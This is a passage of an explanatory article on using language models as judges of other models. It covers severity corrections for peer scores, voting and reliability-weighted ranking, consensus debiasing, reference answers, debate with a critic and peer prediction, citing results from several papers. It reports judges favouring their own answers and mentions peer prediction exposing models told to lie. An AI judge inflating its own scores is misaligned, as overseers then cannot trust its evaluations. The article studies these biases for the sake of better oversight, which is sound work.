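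The effect is larger in a small pool. With five models, each one marks four others, so the slope is −1/4. In Caura.ai's five-model run, Claude Opus 5 had the highest peer score (8.87) and gave the lowest average mark (7.40), while GPT-5.6 had a peer score of 7.98 and gave the highest average mark (8.29). If all the judges had been equally severe, the average marks they gave would have been 7.73 and 7.95. Arithmetic therefore accounts for 0.22 points, about a quarter, of the 0.89-point gap between the marks they gave, and the rest is a real difference in how they mark.

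A judge's average mark can be a misleading measure of its severity. *Claude Fable 5 beat everyone and lost* (2026) describes a run with four models. Fable finished third and was the harshest judge by average mark (7.81). Grok 4.5 finished last, with a peer score of 7.13. Because Grok did not mark its own answers, which were the weakest, a judge of average severity in its place would have given an average of 8.43. No judge in that run averaged above 8.25, so Grok was at least 0.18 points stricter than average, close to Fable's 0.23. The weakest model was therefore one of the strict judges, contrary to the pattern in the larger study.

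### Why a strict judge gains from not marking itself

Leaving out self-scores also gives every model a different panel of judges. Suppose model A marks 1 point below average, model B marks 1 point above, and the other ten are average. A's panel includes B but not A, which raises A's score by 1/11 of a point. B's panel includes A but not B, which lowers B's score by the same amount. A therefore gains 2/11, or about 0.18 points, on B without giving better answers.

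That is enough to change the rankings when scores are close. In the main study, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Mistral Large all scored between 8.34 and 8.37. If better models do grade more strictly, the effect exaggerates their lead rather than compressing it.

Both effects push the correlation between a model's peer score and the marks it gives in the negative direction. Their combined size depends on how much the judges differ in severity. The table shows the correlation to expect among twelve models if severity is unrelated to quality, with both spreads expressed as standard deviations.

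| Spread of severity compared with spread of quality | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| Equal | −0.18 |
| One half | −0.22 |
| One quarter | −0.36 |
| One tenth | −0.68 |

Arithmetic alone would produce the reported correlation of −0.685 only if the judges were almost identical in severity. In the five-model run, the spread of severity was at least 0.3 times the spread of quality. If the twelve judges differed that much, the expected correlation from arithmetic alone would be about −0.3 or closer to zero. The rest could reflect a real tendency of better models to mark strictly, but with twelve models the 95% interval runs from about −0.90 to −0.18, so arithmetic and chance together could still explain the result.

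### Solving for severity and quality together

Subtracting each judge's severity removes the advantage of strict judges. The average mark a judge gives is not a clean measure of severity, however, because it also depends on which answers the judge marks. The solution is to estimate severity and quality at the same time. Let aⱼ be the quality of model j and tᵢ the severity of judge i, with an average severity of zero, and assume that

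mark from judge i for model j = aⱼ − tᵢ

Averaging over the eleven outside judges gives the peer score P of a model, and averaging over the eleven other models gives the average mark G that it hands out:

Pᵢ = aᵢ + tᵢ/11

Gᵢ = (S − aᵢ)/11 − tᵢ

Each model has two unknowns and two equations, which can be solved directly:

tᵢ = [(S − Pᵢ)/11 − Gᵢ] / (1 − 1/121)

aᵢ = Pᵢ − tᵢ/11

For the five-model run, 4 replaces 11 and 16 replaces 121. The published numbers are enough to correct two of the models. The last two columns show how far each model's marks for itself exceed the marks its peers give it, before and after the correction.

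| Model | Peer score | Severity | Corrected score | Self-score minus peer score | The same, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.87 | +0.35 | 8.78 | +0.28 | +0.71 |
| GPT-5.6 | 7.98 | −0.37 | 8.07 | +1.32 | +0.86 |

Correcting for each judge's severity shrinks Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.6 from 0.89 to 0.71 points. GPT-5.6's deficit to Claude Fable 5 falls from 0.13 to 0.04, assuming Fable is a judge of average severity. The correction has a larger effect on the scores models give themselves. Before it, GPT-5.6 appeared to favour itself almost five times as much as Opus 5 did, mostly because GPT-5.6 grades every model generously and Opus 5 grades every model strictly.

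A simpler correction would measure a judge's severity as the difference between its average mark and the overall mean. When every judge has marked every other model, this ranks the models correctly but shrinks the gaps between them slightly, by 1/121 with twelve models and by 1/16 with five. It is riskier when marks are missing or judges see different sets of models. A judge that received weaker answers would look strict, and the correction would raise those answers' marks too much. Fitting all the marks together by regression avoids this, provided enough judges and models overlap.

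The correction is smaller with twelve models. Severity enters a peer score as tᵢ/11, so a judge half a point stricter than average gains about 0.05 points, which matters only between models that are nearly tied. The correction also assumes that a judge is equally strict with every model, so it cannot help if a weak judge underrates only the strongest one.

### Ranking the answers, with the judge's own included

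Judges who rank answers instead of marking them cannot differ in severity, since each has the same ranks to assign. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used ranking with six older models: three versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus. For each question, every model ranked all six answers, including its own, from best to worst, so all six models faced the same panel. The answers were shown in random order without names.

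The researchers tried several voting rules for combining the six rankings and preferred the Kemeny–Young method, which looks for the order that contradicts the judges on as few pairs as possible. If four judges place X above Y and two place Y above X, putting X first contradicts two judges and putting Y first contradicts four. Six models have only 720 possible orders, so a computer can check them all.

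They compared the results with the rankings of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two anonymous answers is better. The votes were on other questions and answers, so they show which models people generally prefer, not which answers in the experiment were best. The next table shows how well the peer rankings and a ranking by accuracy correlate with the Arena ranking. The last column converts the rank agreement of the peer rankings into the number of pairs, out of 15, that are in the wrong order.

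| Test | Accuracy | Peer ranking | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.319 | 0.941 | 1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.311 | 0.907 | 2 |
| MMLU | 0.932 | 0.919 | 2 |
| CEval (exams in Chinese) | 0.227 | 0.714 | 4 |
| Creative writing | – | 0.914 | 1 |

Gao and colleagues state that peer ranking matched human preferences better than accuracy did on every test, but accuracy matched them slightly better on MMLU. Peer ranking's large advantage on GSM8K is not strong evidence that the judges recognised better mathematics. Models of this generation solve most GSM8K problems, so accuracy probably did little to distinguish them. The judges and human voters may also have responded to the same qualities of presentation.

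Combining judges also helped on individual questions. On a general set of questions written by GPT-4, the median correlation with the Arena ranking was 0.571 for the Kemeny–Young order and 0.371 for the best single judge. The mean rose less, from 0.313 for the single judge to 0.367 for the combined order, and results varied widely between questions. Some of that variation is unavoidable, because a model that people usually rank low will sometimes give the best answer, and a judge that correctly ranks that answer first will disagree with the Arena.

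Letting judges rank their own answers brings back self-preference, which *PeerRank* avoided. On the same set, the models ranked themselves 3.14 on average and their peers ranked them 3.57, when both averages would be 3.5 without self-preference. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus each ranked themselves almost a full place higher than their peers did. But on GPT-4's mathematics questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked itself lower than the others did.

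Gao and colleagues ran the Kemeny–Young method with and without the self-rankings to measure their effect on the final order. Most average places moved by less than a third of a place, and the researchers conclude that combining the rankings greatly reduces the influence of self-preference. On the mathematics questions, however, removing the self-rankings changed which model came first. With them, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o led with an average place of 2.25, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 2.37. Without them, Sonnet led at 2.33, ahead of GPT-4o at 2.51.

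## Estimating how reliable each judge is

The peer evaluations run by Margalit, Gao and their colleagues weighted every judge equally. An operator could instead estimate how reliable each judge is and give the more reliable ones more weight. Without true labels, the only evidence of a judge's reliability is how well its verdicts fit those of the others. Weights estimated this way can reduce the noise from erratic judges and sometimes correct a mild shared mistake, but they can fail when most of the panel strongly prefers the wrong answer.

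### What a majority vote can fix

Suppose eleven judges each pick the better of two answers 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will then be right about 75% of the time, more often than any single judge. But if the questions are so hard that each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right only about 25% of the time.

A benchmark usually contains both kinds of question. Suppose each judge is right on 70% of 80 easier questions and 20% of 20 hard ones, or 60% overall. A majority vote of eleven such judges raises this to 74%. Now suppose a new model beats its rival on all 20 hard questions and half of the easier ones, so its correct score is 60 wins. A single judge would give it about 44 wins, and the majority about 40. Voting makes the average verdict more accurate but the new model's score less accurate, because a single judge is wrong on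 80% of the hard questions and the majority is wrong on nearly all of them.

Shared errors can reduce or remove the gain from majority voting, even on easier questions. If all eleven judges make the same mistakes, the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as each judge alone. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the panel's average vote is as noisy as that of fewer than three independent judges.

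*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a panel of powerful models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 235B) with a panel of weaker ones (Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V3.1). The judges compared six answers to each of 650 questions in pairs, seeing every pair in both orders. In the easier test the answers came from six models of clearly different ability, and in the harder test they all came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows how often the verdicts on a pair were inconsistent between the two orders.

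| Panel | Answers | Best single member | Whole panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful | Clearly different | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| Powerful | Similar | 25.0% | 24.5% |
| Weaker | Clearly different | 13.3% | 11.6% |
| Weaker | Similar | 41.5% | 40.0% |

Voting helped both panels a little, but three weaker judges together were much less consistent than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. On similar answers, they were slightly less consistent than Qwen3 4B, a small model that changed its verdict on 38.8% of pairs.

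These figures measure consistency, not accuracy. A judge that always chose the longer answer would be perfectly consistent. Across 13 single judges, the less consistent ones tended to make more errors on RewardBench 2, a labelled test (correlation 0.89). That doesn't show that the panels became more accurate, because voting cancels out random variation in verdicts but keeps any preference the members share.

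Giving every judge an equal vote can also be less accurate than using the best judge alone. If one judge is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, all independently, the majority is right only 79% of the time. An operator who knew these rates would follow the best judge whenever the three disagreed.

### Adding a reliability term to the ranking formula

In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) try to estimate such differences from the verdicts themselves. They selected 20 judges of very different strength, from 1.5 billion to about a trillion parameters, and extended the Bradley–Terry model with one number per judge:

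P(judge k prefers model i to model j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the ratings of the two models, and γₖ is the reliability of judge k. If model i is rated one unit higher than model j, a judge with γ = 2 prefers model i 88% of the time, a judge with γ = 1 does so 73% of the time, and a judge with γ = 0.1 chooses almost at random. Setting every γ to 1 gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

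A computer fits the ratings and reliabilities together:

1. It starts with provisional values and predicts how often each judge will prefer each model.
2. Where a model wins more often than predicted, its rating goes up and its opponent's goes down. The change is larger if the judge has a high γ.
3. Where a judge prefers the higher-rated model more often than predicted, its γ goes up. Where it does so less often, its γ goes down.
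4. The computer repeats these steps until the values settle.

No step uses a true label. A judge gets a high γ if it strongly prefers the models with higher fitted ratings, and those ratings come from the judges' own verdicts.

Different sets of ratings and reliabilities can fit the same verdicts equally well. As in the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, only differences between ratings matter. Doubling every rating while halving every reliability γ also leaves the predictions unchanged. Xu and colleagues therefore require the ratings to sum to zero, and likewise the logarithms of the reliabilities. They prove that this leaves only one solution, provided at least two models differ in quality. As a result, γ only compares judges within one panel.

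The proof also relies on every γ being positive, because reversing all the ratings and making every γ negative would leave the predictions unchanged. The framework excludes this reversed solution by assuming that judges prefer better answers more often than worse ones. If a whole panel preferred the worse answers, the fit would be just as good, but the ranking would be reversed.

### What the weights improved

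The only test against human votes used Chatbot Arena, with 20 models and 10 judges. The weighted ranking had a rank correlation of 0.9955 with the human ranking, compared with 0.9699 for equal weights. A correlation of 0.9955 would result from swapping three pairs of neighbouring models. With equal weights, models were somewhat further from their places in the human ranking.

GPT-4 moved from third place with equal weights to first with estimated weights, which Xu and colleagues present as a correction. Its weighted rating was 0.728 and Claude v1's was 0.725, with almost identical confidence intervals, so the weights removed GPT-4's apparent deficit but did not establish a lead over Claude v1.

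The researchers collected their own dataset of about 36,000 comparisons of 45 models by 18 judges. With so many judges, the weights had little effect on the ranking, and no model moved by more than four places. The weights mattered more in a panel of eight judges of mixed quality. The panel's rank correlation with the weighted ranking from the full dataset was 0.83 with equal weights and 0.92 with estimated weights. Using the same weighting method for both rankings could have favored the estimated weights, but this probably didn't decide the result, since equal weights gave a similar ranking on the full dataset.

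A gain in precision from weighting is harder to establish. The weighted confidence intervals on the 45 models averaged 0.185 and the unweighted ones 0.211. But the two fits use different scales, and the weighted ratings were about 23% less spread out, so these averages aren't directly comparable. In the middle of the ranking, the weighted intervals were about a third narrower, which is a real gain. At the top and bottom they were wider, because uncertainty about the scale affects extreme ratings most.

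In simulations, weighting judges equally produced intervals that missed the true ratings more often as the data grew. Xu and colleagues conclude that more data can make a ranking "more confidently wrong". Their formula implies that the error affects the distances between models more than their order. If all judges see the same pairs and every γ is positive, the better model has the higher expected win rate under each judge, so equal weights give the correct order once there are enough comparisons. They can give the wrong order when data are scarce, when judges see different pairs, or when some judges prefer the worse model.

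### When the weaker judges share a mistake

The framework assumes that judges err independently once their reliabilities and the models' ratings are fixed. Suppose model A is better than model B, but B writes more smoothly. Every judge makes the same number of comparisons. One strong judge prefers A in 90% of them, while ten weak judges are all swayed by B's style.

Because γ must be positive, the fit can either rank B above A and set the strong judge's γ close to zero, which makes its predicted verdicts close to coin tosses, or rank A above B and do the same for the ten weak judges. The better option is the one that loses less log-likelihood, a measure of how well predictions match the verdicts. The table shows the loss per round, in which every judge makes one comparison.

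| Weak judges prefer B | Loss if B is ahead | Loss if A is ahead | Fitted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 0.37 | 0.20 | A first |
| 70% of the time | 0.37 | 0.82 | B first |

Equal weights would put B first in both cases. Estimated weights recover the correct order when the shared mistake is mild, because one judge with a strong preference can outweigh ten with slight preferences. Once the weak judges prefer B more than about 63.5% of the time, the fit produces the wrong order and gives almost no weight to the only judge that was right.

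If the strong judge agrees with the rest that A and B are both far better than ten other models in the pool, those comparisons will raise its γ, and its verdict on A and B will count for more. But the weak judges can also gain high reliabilities from easy comparisons, which then also count on a pair they cannot judge. In a pool of 45 models, only 44 of the 990 possible pairs include the newest model, so about 96% of the pairs used to estimate a judge's reliability would give no information about how it treats that model.

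Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a single γ cannot capture differences between tasks. As a first step, they let γ vary with the length of the question, and no model moved more than one place in the ranking. But question length is a poor measure of whether a judge can follow an answer, so differences between tasks may still affect the ranking more than this test shows.

The data neither clearly show nor rule out that a strong judge can lose weight because other judges share a mistake. On Chatbot Arena, the evaluated models dated from 2023 and included LLaMA 13B and Vicuna 7B, while the judges included much newer and stronger models such as Kimi K2. The good match with human votes is therefore weak evidence about judges that are weaker than the models they grade.

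The mixed panel comes closer to a test. Xu and colleagues describe it as two higher-quality judges, Kimi K2 Thinking and Moonshot v1, and six lower-quality ones. The fit gave the first two the highest reliabilities, at 3.51 and 2.91. But one of the other six, Qwen3 235B, had a γ of 2.84 and ranked fifth of the 45 models for its own answers, so strong judges were less outnumbered than the description suggests.

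Both of the higher-quality judges come from Moonshot AI. The full panel had four judges from this company, and all four were among the five with the highest estimated reliability (γ) on the UltraFeedback dataset. This may be because they judge well, but related models that share preferences can also raise one another's γ, because each pulls the ratings towards verdicts that the others will match.

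Some of the low reliabilities are also hard to interpret. On MT-Bench, DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter chat model had a γ of 1.13, while the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B had 1.80. DeepSeek could have been right where the other judges shared a mistake, or it could have judged erratically. Erratic judging is plausible, since Feng and colleagues found DeepSeek V3.1 less consistent than Qwen3 4B.

Reliability can also change between datasets. Llama 4 Scout's γ was about a twentieth of Qwen 2.5 7B's on MT-Bench but about 1.3 times Qwen's in the mixed panel. The researchers found that reliabilities on MT-Bench and UltraFeedback mostly agreed, so this is a large exception. Comparing each judge's γ with its agreement with human votes on the same pairs would show whether the fit identifies accurate judges or merely typical ones.

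### Pulling every judge towards the average

*UDA* (Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment), by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), also uses the consensus in place of true labels, but it adjusts individual comparisons instead of giving each judge a fixed weight. Ten models answered 500 prompts from ArenaHard and judged one another's answers in pairs, producing 450,000 verdicts. The researchers first calculated ordinary Elo ratings from each judge's verdicts and averaged them across the panel.

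They then trained a small neural network to bring each judge's ratings closer to this average. For every comparison, the network receives numerical representations of the two answers and of the judge's own answer to the same prompt. The judge's own answer can be used to detect whether it prefers answers that resemble its own. The network returns a corrected result, such as a 70% win, and determines how far the comparison moves the ratings.

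Zhang and colleagues applied the network, without further training, to 100 new prompts with human labels. The average correlation between one judge's ratings and the human ones rose from 0.651 to 0.812, and the spread between judges' ratings fell by 63%. Before the correction, judges' ratings of themselves ranged from 21% below to 56% above the ratings other judges gave them. Afterwards, they ranged from 15% below to 4% above.

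The plain average of all ten judges did better still, with a correlation of 0.89. An operator with verdicts from the whole panel would therefore have done better by averaging them. The network is more useful when the panel is too expensive to run every time, because it can bring a single judge's verdicts closer to the panel's.

Better judging may also explain less of the improvement than it appears to. In the published update rule, the network's estimate replaces the judge's verdict, and the network takes only the three texts as input. Weak judges may have caught up with strong ones largely because their verdicts on the new prompts no longer affected the ratings.

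A further experiment shows why agreement between judges is a risky target. When Zhang and colleagues removed the information about the judge's own answer, the spread between judges fell even further, by 66%, but the correlation with human ratings dropped to 0.510, lower than with no correction. They call this a "false consensus".

They also offer a simplified proof that moving judges towards their average cannot increase the panel's total error. However, the move may not reduce the error either. Suppose two judges underrate a new model by 90 Elo points and a third rates it correctly, so the average error is 60 points. If each judge moves halfway to the average, the errors become 75, 75 and 30. The total is still 180 points, and the only accurate judge is now wrong. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel, but the total would not fall for a panel of weak judges that all miss the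 same strength. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method could reinforce a bias that most judges share.

### Using a few true labels to limit the judge's errors

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* uses true labels instead of a consensus. Like prediction-powered inference, it combines a few of these with many judge verdicts, in this case to estimate how often one model fails. It chooses the failure rate and the two judge error rates that together make all the labels and verdicts most probable. An operator would have to repeat this for every model in a ranking.

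With few labels, this search can produce unrealistic error rates. The paper therefore confines each rate to a range calculated from the labelled answers. For example, if a human finds 20 bad answers among these and the judge rejected 15 of them, the method allows a true negative rate (q) between roughly 62% and 83%. The range narrows as more labels arrive. Because it is a 75% interval, the true rate will sometimes fall outside it. Confining the rates this way adds a little bias but reduces noise.

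On toxic comments and unsafe replies, the method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of other corrections using the same labels, a modest gain equivalent to having roughly 10% more labels. Sorting the answers by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately reduced the error by up to 23% on the toxic comments and by more than 30% on the unsafe replies, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. In both main tests the judge was larger than the evaluated model (Llama 3.1 8B judged Qwen 2.5 0.5B, and Llama 3.3 70B judged Alpaca 7B), so the results don't show how well the method works with a weaker judge.

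According to the paper's theory, an accurate estimate of p matters much more than an accurate estimate of q when the model being judged rarely fails. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time gets a measured score of 74% from a judge with p = q = 0.8. If the evaluator mistakenly uses p = 0.85 to correct this score, the result is 83.1%, almost 7 points too low. The same mistake in q gives 90.8%, less than a point too high.

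In the earlier example with 200 labels and 10,000 judge verdicts, when the judge's error rates were unknown, the combined estimate could be at most as precise as one from about 240 labels alone. The paper's formula implies that knowing p and q exactly would raise this limit to about 1,900 labels. An evaluator rarely knows these rates exactly for a new model, since rates measured on an older one may not apply.

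The methods differ mainly in what the operator must supply and what must be true for the correction to work.

| Method | Needed besides the panel's or judge's verdicts | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Nothing | Most judges are right on each question |
| Judge-aware ranking | Enough overlap between comparisons | Judges err independently, and each has one reliability |
| Unsupervised debiasing | Each judge's own answer to every prompt | The panel's average is close to the truth |
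| Constrained likelihood | True labels for some of each model's answers | The judge's error rates are the same on labelled and unlabelled answers |

Only the last method can detect a mistake that every judge makes, but a few labels are enough to check whether a panel's consensus is usable. In the example with eleven judges, the majority was right 75% of the time on manageable questions and 25% of the time on questions too hard for the judges. If an expert labels 20 comparisons from the new model's hardest questions, a panel that is right 75% of the time will match the expert on more than half of them in about 99 cases out of 100, while a panel that is right 25% of the time will almost never do so. Twenty labels are still far too few to measure the model's score.

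## Helping a weak judge: reference answers, debate and peer prediction

Weighting the judges on a panel cannot give them knowledge that none of them has, but an operator can change their task. A judge given a reference answer only has to compare two texts. In a debate, stronger models argue in front of the judge about whether an answer is right. In peer prediction, a small model predicts one model's answer after reading another's, instead of giving a verdict. Correct references help most reliably, but someone has to write them. Debate has helped some judges and not others, and peer prediction has so far been better at exposing models told to lie than at identifying correct answers.

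### Comparing an answer with a correct one

Matching a short answer to a reference takes little ability. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a small text classifier trained on a million examples of questions, answers and references. On GPQA's science questions, it correctly graded 90.6% of the answers from Gemma 3 1B and 95.5% of those from the much larger Gemma 3 27B, so the larger model's answers were no harder to compare with the reference.

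Long answers are a harder test. For *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with full worked answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions. Human experts marked the 1,200 answers, failing any that contained a mistake, and the researchers dropped the 14% on which the experts reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models served as judges.

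The table shows the judges' chance-corrected agreement with the experts. It covers only questions that GPT-4o answered correctly, so that GPT-4o's answers could also serve as references.

| Reference given to the judge | All questions | Questions the judge had got right | Questions the judge had got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a human | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Written by GPT-4o and checked | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
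| None | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Deliberately wrong | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

References helped most on questions the judge could not answer. They did not fully close the gap, perhaps because a judge that cannot solve a problem also struggles to follow an unfamiliar solution. Overall agreement was 0.50 when the judge received a correct reference for a different question, about the same as with no reference, so the benefit came from the reference's content.

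A weak judge with a good reference could also beat a strong judge without one. With human references, Qwen 2.5 7B gave better verdicts than GPT-4o did without references, although Qwen had solved only 46.3% of the finance questions and GPT-4o had solved 68.1%. GPT-4o was one of the six evaluated models, so some of the answers Qwen judged came from a stronger model. But the agreement figures pool all six models' answers, so they don't show whether GPT-4o's score was still too low.

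A judge's own answer is no substitute for a supplied reference. On questions GPT-4o could not answer, its agreement in pairwise judging fell from 0.86 to 0.16 when it used its own answers as references.

The professionals took about an hour to write and check each question and its reference, but the same reference can be used to grade every model that answers the question. The true labels used in prediction-powered inference apply to only one model's answers, so the evaluator needs new ones at each release.

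### When the reference is wrong

MT-Bench originally came with reference answers written by GPT-4. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 they used and found that 15 were wrong or used invalid reasoning.

A judge that follows a wrong reference answer rejects correct answers and accepts any that repeat the mistake. If whoever wrote the references knows less than the evaluated models and shares their mistakes, the judge can rank worse models above better ones. Dorner and colleagues proved this for a judge that uses its own answers as the references.

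In the experiment with deliberately wrong references, agreement fell to 0.21. A judge that rejected every answer would have scored zero, so the judges must sometimes have accepted correct answers that contradicted the reference. This helps when the reference is wrong, but the same tendency could lead a judge to disregard a correct reference.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether 13 judges would follow a reference answer that was false. They replaced the references in four sets of factual questions with false ones, and asked the judges whether each answer was correct according to the reference. Half the answers matched it, so guessing would give 50%. On science questions with random replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 96.0% to 36.2%, while GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points. Mostly, the judges erred by rejecting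 answers that matched the false reference.

Larger judges were not reliably better at following the reference. Training for long reasoning seemed to matter more, since Qwen3 30B fell to 49.3% while its reasoning version fell only to 85.2%. Asking ordinary judges to reason step by step did not solve the problem.

When a weak judge marks a strong model, the danger is instead that the reference is right and the judge is wrong. In one test, the researchers took questions that a judge had answered incorrectly and measured how accurately it graded with the original reference and with its own wrong answer as the reference. The judge was about as accurate with the original reference, even though that reference always contradicted its answer. This result sits uneasily with the conclusion of Lee, Hwang and colleagues that judges compare reliably when the reference agrees with their own answer. Judges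 may set aside a wrong answer more easily than a correct one, which is encouraging for anyone who supplies a weak judge with good references.

### Tasks with many good answers

For an essay or a lesson plan, the reference is only one good answer among many. *References Improve LLM Alignment* (2026) tested 11 judges on such open-ended evaluation, using GPT-4o's answers as references. A prompt that explained how to use the reference improved results by 6.8 percentage points over judging without a reference. Adding the reference without that explanation gave a modest gain.

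References made less difference in *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching. The paper compared three judges' verdicts with those of human raters on 48 tasks, using different prompts. A prompt with an expert's reference did at least as well as a plain one, but adding step-by-step reasoning to the reference made the verdicts worse. All three judges were capable models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2), so they may have had little need for a reference.

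Neither result establishes how a judge treats an answer that is better than the reference. If the judge rewards similarity to the reference, a new model that takes a better approach will lose points. The judge would have to recognise the improvement on its own, which a weak judge may not be able to do.

### Adding a critic

Debate needs no reference answer. Two models argue in front of a judge, in the hope that each will expose mistakes by the other that the judge would have missed. Early results with language models were mixed. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped judges who could not see the text under discussion, though much of the benefit may have come from debaters quoting it. Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weak models judge strong ones in mathematics, coding, logic and multimodal reasoning, and found smaller gains over consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer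 without an opponent.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a version of debate in which the judge sees the whole problem. One copy of a model, the proposer, writes a solution, and a second copy, the critic, says whether it agrees. Both then argue for two rounds, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is correct. Neither debater has to defend a position it thinks is false. The consultancy baseline uses the same solution and judge but no critic.

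The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with answers a program can check. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that accepts everything does badly.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain over consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
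| Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The three large gains were statistically clear. For the other two pairs, the experiment could have missed a gain of up to about 3 to 5 points. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals added no measurable gain. On the programming problems, a second consultant with its own solution did not help as much as the critic did, so the gain did not come simply from more text or computation.

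### What the critic does to a score

A higher macro-F1 doesn't show whether the evaluated model's score rose or fell. Elasky and colleagues also report how much more often each judge accepted correct and incorrect solutions after seeing the critic's first statement. Subtracting the change for incorrect solutions from the change for correct ones gives the change in p + q − 1, the factor by which a judge shrinks real differences between models.

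| Judge | Correct solutions accepted (points) | Wrong solutions accepted (points) | Change in p + q − 1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | +1.8 | −35.0 | +36.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +12.3 | −20.5 | +32.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +33.3 | +8.5 | +24.8 |
| gpt-oss-20B | +0.9 | +4.5 | −3.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | +3.4 | −0.6 | +4.0 |

Qwen3.5 35B had been too lenient, and the critic made it reject far more wrong programs. Opus 4.5 had been rejecting many correct puzzle solutions from the stronger Opus 4.6, and the critic led it to accept a third more of them.

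If the solutions were correct as often as when the debaters worked alone, the critic would lower Qwen3.5 122B's score by about 8 points, raise Opus 4.6's by about 24 and leave Gemini 3.1 Pro's unchanged. Gemini's judge still improved greatly. It accepted more correct solutions and fewer wrong ones, and the two changes cancelled out in the score. A critic can therefore correct both underrating and overrating, and can improve a judge's decisions even when the score stays the same.

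### Why debate failed for two judges

Elasky and colleagues found two explanations for why three of the five pairs succeeded. In those three, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was hardly better than the judge, or slightly worse. The gap in solving ability does not explain the pattern. Qwen3 4B was 13 points behind its debaters and gained nothing, while Qwen3.5 35B was less than 9 points behind and gained 14.

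Those two judges also checked solutions less often when there was a critic. In a sample of correct verdicts, the researchers found that gpt-oss-20B had worked through the solution itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. With a critic, it tended to summarise the disagreement instead of resolving it.

The researchers acknowledge that, with only five pairs, these conditions are a hypothesis that fits the results. In each pair, either both conditions held or neither did, so the experiment cannot show which matters more. The size of the gain also depends on the prompt. When the researchers removed instructions telling Qwen3.5 35B to distrust the proposer and verify everything, its verdicts under consultancy improved and debate's advantage fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

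On the programming problems, the weaker judge, Qwen3.5 35B, reached a macro-F1 of 0.85 after reading the critic's first statement, while the stronger Qwen3.5 122B reached 0.80 without a critic. But the critic was also Qwen3.5 122B, so both scores depended on the stronger model's judgement. In all three successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's own, so an evaluator could have done about as well by using the critic's verdict alone.

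This makes debate less useful for judging a newly released model that beats all the others, because the only equally strong critic is the model itself. As its own critic, it may repeat its mistakes, and the critics' errors in these experiments were mostly failures to object to wrong solutions. The study also gave each judge only one model to mark, so it doesn't show whether a critic would make a ranking of several models more accurate.

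### Predicting answers instead of grading them

Peer prediction comes from economics, where researchers designed it to obtain honest reports from people when nobody can check the truth. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. Several participants answer the same question. A separate model, which the paper calls the expert and which can be very small, predicts one participant's answer (the target) with and without seeing another's (the source). The source earns

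reward = log Pr(target's answer given source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

The reward is positive if the source's answer makes the target's answer easier to predict. Every participant takes each role in turn, and its score is its average reward as a source.

Suppose the question is 17 × 24 and the target answers 408. A small predictor can't multiply these numbers reliably and gives 408 a probability of 0.10. The table uses invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

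| Source's answer | Probability of the target's answer afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct working that leads to 408 | 0.60 | ln(0.60/0.10) = +1.79 |
| "Several hundred" | 0.12 | ln(0.12/0.10) = +0.18 |
| Convincing but false working that leads to 398 | 0.04 | ln(0.04/0.10) = −0.92 |

The correct answer scores highest, even though the predictor was never told which answer was right. A vague answer scores low, so the method also rewards useful detail.

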